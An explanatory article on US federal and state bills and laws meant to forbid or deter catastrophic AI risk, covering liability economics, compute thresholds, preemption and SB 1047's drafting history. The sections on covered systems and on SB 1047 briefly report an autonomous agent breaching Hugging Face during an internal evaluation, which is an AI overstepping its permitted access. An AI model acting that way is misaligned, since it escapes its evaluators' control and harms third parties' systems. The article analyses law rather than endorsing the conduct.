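# Laws forbidding AI systems from creating catastrophic or irreversible risk

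## What would it mean to outlaw a catastrophic AI risk?

A law against catastrophic AI risk forbids people and companies from developing, releasing or using an artificial intelligence system that could cause, or substantially help someone cause, mass death, enormous damage or human extinction. Legislators, mostly in the United States, have drafted such laws since 2024. They had in mind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. The feared harms include an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on a power grid and a system that its operators can no longer control. No American law of this kind appears to have been in force in early December 2026. The laws that legislatures did pass mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing about the risk.

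Such a law can be broken even if nobody gets hurt, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. But police can measure a driver's blood alcohol, and accident statistics show how alcohol affects drivers. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model, so the wording of the prohibition and the rules on who must prove what are unusually important.

### Five kinds of rule

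Lawmakers can go after the same danger with different kinds of rule, and one bill often combines several.

- A ban on conduct: nobody may train a frontier model without a government licence.
- A ban on creating a level of risk: no developer may release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass death.
- A ban on a capability: nobody may build a system that is able to take control away from humanity.
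- Liability after harm: a developer whose model helped cause a disaster must compensate the victims.
- A duty to disclose: a developer must publish how it tests for catastrophic risk and report serious incidents.

A ban on conduct is the easiest kind to check, since an inspector needs to know only whether the act took place, but it may have little to do with danger. According to the *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's survey of five states, Illinois's SB 315 prohibits anyone from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. A developer that files and pays complies with that clause even if its model is dangerous.

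An AI system's capability is what it can do, while its risk also depends on who can access it and what safeguards surround it. A model that can design a pathogen but is kept in a secure laboratory with a handful of vetted users may pose less risk than a weaker model that anyone can download. Under a ban on creating risk, unlike a pure capability ban, safeguards and limits on access count in the developer's favor.

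Liability and disclosure laws both let the developer decide whether to release a system. New York's A 8833, which failed, would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries, so they would have paid even if they had taken every sensible precaution. A disclosure law can also hold developers to what they publish. New York's attorney general will be able to penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the developer still chooses what to commit to in that framework.

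### Rules and standards

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a "standard". "No model above 10²⁶ training operations" is a rule because the legislature has decided in advance what is forbidden, and the developer can look it up. "No unreasonable risk" is a standard because a judge or regulator decides later what counts as unreasonable, based on the facts of the case. In traffic law, a posted speed limit is a rule and the offence of careless driving is a standard.

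A numerical rule gives certainty, but it forbids some harmless large models and permits some dangerous small ones, and the number becomes outdated as the technology changes. A standard can accommodate new evidence without an amendment, but a developer may learn only in court whether a release was lawful, and two judges may disagree.

Most legal texts mix rules and standards. New York's final RAISE Act identifies developers by a threshold number of training operations, which is a rule. It then defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The casualty and damage thresholds work like rules, while "foreseeable and material" is a standard.

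### Penalties and timing

A prohibition can be civil or criminal. Breaking a civil prohibition leads to money penalties, damages or a court order. A crime can lead to prison, and serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway.

Penalties vary widely across current laws and bills. New York's civil penalties stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's heaviest duties begin at annual revenue of $500 million, so $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for any company subject to them. The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of certain provisions, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Certain company decision-makers could face prison,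 according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and so could individuals with no tie to a company.

Governments must also choose when to act. They can require testing or a licence before release, intervene when a warning sign appears, or wait for the harm and then punish or compensate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, takes the second approach. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), from the telecommunications news outlet Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Companies that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Acting early sometimes means stopping a model that would have hurt nobody, but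 waiting works poorly for harms that could leave no one alive to compensate.

### Burden of proof and injunctions

The burden of proof determines which side must prove its case and how convincingly. An American prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the party that sues only needs to show that its version is more likely than not.

For catastrophic AI risk, the first part, who bears the burden of proof, may matter more. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so both sides will often have little evidence, and the party with the burden will then lose. Doubtful models go ahead if a regulator must prove they are too dangerous, but wait if the developer must prove they are safe enough. In September 2026, Senate negotiators leaned towards putting the burden on developers. They debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking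 reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a person who disobeys it is in contempt of court. Courts can grant one before any harm occurs. When deciding whether to grant one early in a case, a federal judge normally considers how likely the applicant is to win, whether the applicant faces harm that money cannot repair, how the order would burden each side, and the public interest.

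Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that uses this approach and would bind Anthropic itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could halt a model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act would instead let the department issue the order itself. Going through a judge gives the company an independent hearing, but it may take too long in an emergency.

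### Federal preemption

Preemption determines whether a state law remains in force when Congress legislates on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also write a clause that displaces state law across a whole field. Such a clause may set a ceiling, which voids stricter state rules, or a floor, which voids only weaker ones. A state ban on dangerous models would remain in force under a floor but might not under a ceiling.

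Congress had enacted neither for frontier AI by late November 2026. The Trump administration had instead tried a legislative framework, a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, and an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation only where Congress has given it the power, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that the commission has that power.

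The policy dispute is partly about cost and partly about speed. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard because companies operating in every state would otherwise face conflicting duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects even to a three-year freeze on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel that Keith covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

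The House's FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state ban on creating unreasonable risk does not fit neatly into any of those subjects, so a court might well have to decide whether the Act blocks it. One of the bill's sponsors now proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed instead.

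### Which systems a law covers

Few people want a law on catastrophic AI risk to apply to spam filters, so drafters define "covered systems", the models or systems that the statute applies to. Drafters would ideally select these by how dangerous they are, but they use proxies because danger becomes apparent only through testing, and a company needs to know before it tests whether the law applies.

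The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's final act and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. So did Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10²⁵, with annual adjustment, and the European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵.

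Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under it, although the two models would probably be hard to tell apart.

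Training compute is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Better training methods make a model more capable for the same compute, and so does training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A count of training operations also leaves out extra computation used while the model is answering. A specialised biology model may use far fewer than 10²⁶ training operations and still matter more for pandemic risk than a large chatbot.

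A cost test has a different weakness, because a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer training runs as computing gets cheaper. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training takes over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the law applies, but at $1 an hour it costs $70 million and falls below the threshold.

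Revenue thresholds exempt small firms and universities. New York's heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they miss a laboratory that has billions from investors but few customers. Anthropic's framework partly fixes this by also covering any developer that builds very large models and spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Kill Switch Act counts only what an operator earned from the system itself in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude a new system during its first months on the market, when people know least about it.

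That bill also apparently would not have covered the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. New York's definition of catastrophic risk is wider on this point, since it extends to a developer's own storage and use of a model.

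### What is in force

The finding that no American law in force prohibits unreasonable catastrophic AI risk rests on several partial surveys. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes federal proposals for audits, testing and shutdown powers, none of which has become law. As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required even a risk evaluation before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The institute is a campaign group proposing a statute that would require such an evaluation and ban the most dangerous systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

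At the state level, Tam describes duties to publish, report, audit and protect whistleblowers in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Steptoe's tracker shows no operative ban either, but it stops on 3 August and covers only five states, so an obscure statute elsewhere is possible, though unlikely. New York came closest to a ban with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which required safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amendment in March 2026 replaced that text, and creating a dangerous model is not among the violations in Wiley's account of the final version.

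Ordinary law still applies. Victims can sue for negligence, and developing a biological weapon is a federal crime with or without AI.

| Law or bill | Main kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ban on creating risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Ban on creating risk | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Duty to disclose | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
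| California SB 53 | Duty to disclose | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to disclose, with audits | Signed July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| New York A 8833 | Liability after harm | Failed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ban on conduct, with emergency orders | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Duty to disclose, with audits | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Duty to disclose, with emergency orders | Outline only |
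| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on a capability | In committee in both chambers |

The federal entries will soon change, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and must then be reintroduced. Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the superintelligence ban then (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice on its text when they published their outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto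 takes two-thirds of each chamber.

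## Why forbid the risk instead of making developers pay for the harm?

A company that must pay for every injury it causes has a reason to prevent injuries, and no official needs to tell it how. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, relies partly on that incentive. If the incentive worked perfectly for AI, a legislature could let developers release any system they wanted and rely on courts to make them pay for the harm.

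Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when lawsuits are enough and when the state should control conduct in advance, as a ban on creating unreasonable risk does. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compared liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

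### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the comparison into mathematics. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise the combined cost of care and expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

But the firm has assets of only y, and victims sue it with probability q. It therefore minimises

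x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the firm can pay in full and victims always sue, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A developer worth $100 billion whose model could cause $10 trillion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of that amount, so it has a financial reason to ignore the rest. A $1 billion safeguard that reduced the chance of disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand would save society $10 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $100 million in expected liability. A developer that considered only lawsuits would not buy it. Even a company worth $1 trillion would only break even on the safeguard.

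The extra danger can be large. The figures in Shavell's numerical example fit a curve on which each extra dollar spent on care reduces the probability of an accident by nearly a tenth. On that curve, a firm that considers only 1 percent of the harm when deciding how much to spend accepts an accident probability 100 times the level that is best for society. Nobody knows how much each extra dollar of AI safety spending reduces the probability of an accident.

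A negligence rule reduces the problem slightly. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care removes all of its liability, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a court would expect the $1 billion safeguard, installing it saves the developer all $200 million of its expected damages instead of half, but the safeguard still costs five times that amount.

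The chance of a lawsuit matters as much as the developer's assets. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, and when millions of people each lose a little, none of them may find it worthwhile to sue. Investigators of an engineered pandemic might never learn which AI model, if any, had helped the people who made the pathogen. If humanity went extinct, no one could sue, so the threat of damages would give even the richest developer no reason to take care. Its staff would still have a personal reason, since they would die too, but their own lives would be a tiny part of the loss.

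### The case for relying on liability

Regulators, however, often know less than firms about the risks. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all. In his example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. Firms that could do less than $55,000 of harm then spend too much, and more dangerous firms spend too little. Liability lets each firm adjust its spending on care to its own risk.

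In an example with invented numbers, liability alone worked better than the standard when firms had $70,000 in assets and victims sued 65 percent of the time, but the standard worked better when firms had $60,000 and victims sued half the time. This suggests that fairly modest shortfalls in firms' assets and in how often victims sue can make regulation the better choice. The shortfall is enormous for a developer that can pay only 1 percent of the loss.

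The knowledge gap is wide for frontier AI too. A developer sees its own training data, test results and customer traffic, while a regulator may see only what the developer shows it. An official who guesses wrong could keep a useful medical or cybersecurity model off the market for years. Regulation also costs money even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts are needed only after an accident.

In an extension of his model, however, Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability when the regulator can see a danger that the firm underestimates. A government might, for instance, have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

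Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI by making companies bear the cost of the risks they impose on everyone else. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that current law falls short, because victims must prove negligence and the law limits punitive damages. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the three changes he proposes: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

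### Insurance and punitive damages

A firm that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who considers buying $100,000 of coverage. Most of the premium would pay for $90,000 of losses that he would never bear. The law can require firms to insure anyway, and insurers that can observe precautions can charge careless firms more. If insurers cannot observe precautions, the requirement may make firms less careful, because the insurer would pay for the harm. Insurers of AI developers would also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

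Insurance increases the amount available to compensate victims, but the largest losses would still exceed it. The table shows how much of a loss victims could collect from the $100 billion developer, with and without $400 billion of insurance.

| Loss | Developer alone | Developer with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 5% |

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that compensation would be impossible, such as the losses at the bottom of the table. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a developer's system causes a smaller accident, so that the developer pays for the risk of a disaster before one happens.

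Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $100 million of expected harm. To cover that harm through the smaller accident, which has only a 1 percent chance of happening, a court must add $10 billion in punitive damages to the $500 million in compensation. Before release, the developer then faces expected damages of $105 million, equal to the total expected harm, so it has the right incentive even though no court could ever hear a case about the catastrophe.

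The size of the punitive award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance were one in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, the developer's entire worth, and at higher risks the developer would again be unable to pay in full. A jury would also have to estimate this probability, and the difficulty of estimating it is already a problem for regulation. Even the $10 billion award is 20 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the Constitution.

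Weil himself sees a risk that companies would work hard to eliminate small accidents, which serve as warnings, without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk, so they would not cover a model whose first serious failure is the catastrophe.

Shavell suggests another solution, a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but it can pay $10,000 for creating a 1 percent chance of that damage. An AI developer that created a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss would owe $10 billion a year. A developer with $100 billion could pay that for a while, but the government would need to know the probability in advance to set the tax.

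### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that happens anyway, so it may release more models than society would want. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm too, without requiring the court to decide how much care was enough.

American courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, tells them to consider six factors:

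- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the activity suits the place where it happens;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon.

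Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* puts frontier AI development in this category. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps his case, although many people use them. A judge might still reject the classification. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court declined to hold a company strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a rail car, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. If better testing could have prevented an AI disaster, the same reasoning would require the victims to prove negligence.

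The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures that would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would pay for harm above the bill's casualty and damage thresholds whether or not it was at fault, and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves.

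The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published in July, mainly argues that victims cannot prove a developer was careless when the evidence is inside its laboratory. The institute also objects to contracts that push liability onto smaller companies that build on a model. The bill would void such clauses and exempt ordinary users, cloud providers, universities and most companies that deploy someone else's model.

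The bill has a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numerical values that let other people run and modify it. Such a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model that anyone derives from it, within five years of release. But nobody can recall published weights, and someone could use them to cause a disaster in the sixth year. The developer would probably argue that its liability had ended, while victims would cite the bill's general liability clause, which has no five-year limit.

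The ARCH Act does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages, so the $100 billion developer in the earlier example would still have only 1 percent of a $10 trillion loss at stake. The bill lets a state attorney general seek injunctions and civil penalties, but its central clause imposes liability for harm and does not forbid any release, so it gives a court little basis for stopping a dangerous model before it causes harm.

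### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model's tests. A developer with a similar protocol could instead accept the European Union's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

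The shield would have removed liability for ordinary negligence. A developer that overlooked a danger any sensible company would have noticed could have avoided liability, because it was careless but not reckless. The shield would also have covered only the worst outcomes, so victims could still have sued a careless developer over a chemical attack that injured 99 people, but not over one that injured 100.

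Publishing a protocol would not have guaranteed much care in exchange. The developer would have chosen its own risk thresholds and given only an illustrative summary of what it might do when a model reached one. In most regulated industries, as Shavell notes, a company that meets the safety rules can still be sued. American nuclear law limits how much a plant's owner can owe after an accident, but it also requires a licence and insurance.

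OpenAI initiated the bill, according to Cutinello, who covered a Senate hearing for The Daily Line. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Another OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of conflicting state requirements and called for a federal framework. Critics considered the bill unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

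The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It had not moved since then as of mid-June, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first. They instead chose SB 315, a disclosure law that passed the House unanimously, as Schweikert reported for Capitol News Illinois.

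### Which risks each tool can reach

Liability works well for accidents that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for. It makes developers use what they know about their own models, and strict liability covers harm even from a release that regulators had approved. For larger but survivable disasters, Shavell generally favours combining regulation with liability. The state sets a minimum standard, and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability, so it restricts harmless work less.

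That division of labour fails when a company could pay for only a tiny part of the harm it might cause. In Shavell's model, the threat of damages then no longer leads any company to take more care than regulation requires, so regulation alone determines how much care companies take. This may well be true of a developer whose system could cause a $10 trillion loss, and it is true of any developer whose system could cause human extinction.

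A prohibition can address those risks only if officials can enforce it before the disaster. A fine imposed afterwards has the same limits as damages, since the company may be bankrupt and the court may no longer exist. The threat of prison can deter executives whose company could never pay for the harm, but only if prosecutors can charge them for the dangerous release itself, before the model has harmed anyone.

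## How did California and New York write a ban on unreasonable AI risk, and what happened to it?

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have forbidden dangerous releases of AI models whether or not anybody got hurt. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. Most of the bill concerned safety plans, tests and audits, and the ban was a single sentence in section 22603(c).

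The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". It would also have barred them from using such a model themselves, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

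### Who and what the ban covered

The ban applied to developers, meaning whoever first trained a covered model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model (trained it further on new data) also became a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The ban did not cover ordinary users, cloud companies or most firms that build apps on other companies' models. It apparently did not cover government agencies either, because the bill defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization.

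Developers were also responsible for some copies of their models. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning can change a model for far less than $10 million, so this reading leaves out some altered copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, cites OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that this amounts to about 200,000 tokens, compared with a leaked estimate of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training.

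The definition might therefore have excluded a copy of a model whose safeguards someone had cheaply removed. The attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled whatever the copy did. Other clauses required developers to consider such modifications when they tested a model.

The ban covered a developer's private use of a model, such as having an unreleased model write code for its other products, as well as the model's release. It exempted training and reasonable evaluation, because a developer can discover what a model does only by building and testing it. But the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was in an internal evaluation, so SB 1047's ban could have applied only if a court had decided that the evaluation was not reasonable. The bill's separate duties to protect models from misuse and to report safety incidents within 72 hours had no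 such exemption.

The ban covered unreasonable risks even if the developer did not know about them. Elsewhere, the same section required the developer only to take reasonable care. On a literal reading, a developer could have run every sensible test and still broken the ban by missing a danger that no test would have revealed. A judge might have avoided that result by holding that a risk nobody could have discovered is not unreasonable.

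The June draft prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text changed "can" to "will" and added "materially". Nearly any powerful model can contribute to a disaster under some circumstances, so the June wording came close to banning release based on capability alone. "Will" gave more weight to how likely harm was, taking into account safeguards and limits on access. "Materially" presumably excluded trivial help, although the bill did not define it.

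The attorney general could sue over any violation, but could collect civil penalties from a developer only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that released a dangerous model might therefore have paid nothing if no harm followed. The bill did not attach the same condition to injunctions, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release before any harm occurred. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

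### From excluding danger to taking care

Wiener's bill originally demanded much more of developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

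A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model if it installed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. But it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The draft excused good-faith mistakes if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

By early June, the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". It excused developers from the bill's later requirements if they gave "reasonable assurance" that their model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers had to assess a model's safety before training it but had to train it to find out whether it was safe. This was a fair objection to the exemption, but developers could still train under safeguards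 without claiming it.

The Assembly committee accepted the objection and removed the exemption. It also saw little sense in excusing some of the largest models from a bill based on the premise that such models were risky. Developers would no longer have to make an impossible prediction, but every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

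The protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Even that level may be hard to reach for rare failures of an AI model. If 3,000 independent attempts to get weapon instructions from a model all fail, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A popular model may receive far more than 1,000 such attempts.

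In August, legislators replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." The protocol now had to describe protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing an unreasonably risky model. This shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer that could not be confident about its model would have failed the old test however hard it had worked, but it could pass the new one by acting as a sensible company would, even if something went wrong.

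The final bill listed four considerations for judging care:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk.

The comparison with other developers could have protected a company whose competitors were equally careless, but the bill made all four considerations "relevant but not conclusive". American courts have also long been willing to find a whole industry negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

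The Assembly committee had meanwhile made the ban stricter, although developers' duty of care became easier to meet. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this arguably required them only to try, so it replaced the wording with a flat prohibition.

| Draft of SB 1047 | What the developer had to establish | Wording of the ban on release |
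|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | That it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or else that it had safeguards | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained |
| Early June | Reasonable assurance of no hazardous capability, to get the exemption | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained |
| Late June | Reasonable assurance in the protocol, plus an auditor's certificate from 2028 | No release if the model "can" cause or enable critical harm |
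| August, final | Reasonable care, with annual audits from 2026 | No release if it "will" cause or materially enable critical harm |

### Would developers have had to prove that their models were safe?

Opponents, including the chamber and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill required proof nobody could give. The chamber also wanted liability for misuse to fall on the user who intended the harm, not the developer, because a developer could not foresee every misuse of its model. Liability for misuse especially mattered to developers that publish model weights, since they lose control of the weights once they are published.

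Supporters replied that the bill affected only very expensive models and mostly required what the leading companies already claimed to do. The committee's analysis described risk assessments, and a prohibition for extreme cases, as "the bare minimum". It quoted an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. To reassure open-source developers, the committee limited the shutdown duty to models that a developer still controlled.

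The opponents' claim about proof fits the March draft well, because a developer had to rule out a danger in advance to avoid the safeguards. But under the final bill, the attorney general would have had to sue and, under the ordinary rule in civil cases, prove that the developer had released a model with an unreasonable risk, so the claim fits that version poorly.

Even so, the developer would have had to produce much of that evidence. It would have had to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and send the attorney general a signed statement every year that covered the risk of its own protocol being insufficient. A developer that skipped this work would have broken the law even if its model was harmless.

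The committee also denied that SB 1047 created a state licensing system, but its own June amendments came close to creating one. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The August version kept annual audits but let developers release models without a certificate.

The August changes won over some critics. Anthropic, which had asked for major amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and wanted Congress to set the rules.

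### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, says he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This weakness of compute thresholds is at least as good a reason to add smaller models to the law as to drop the larger ones.

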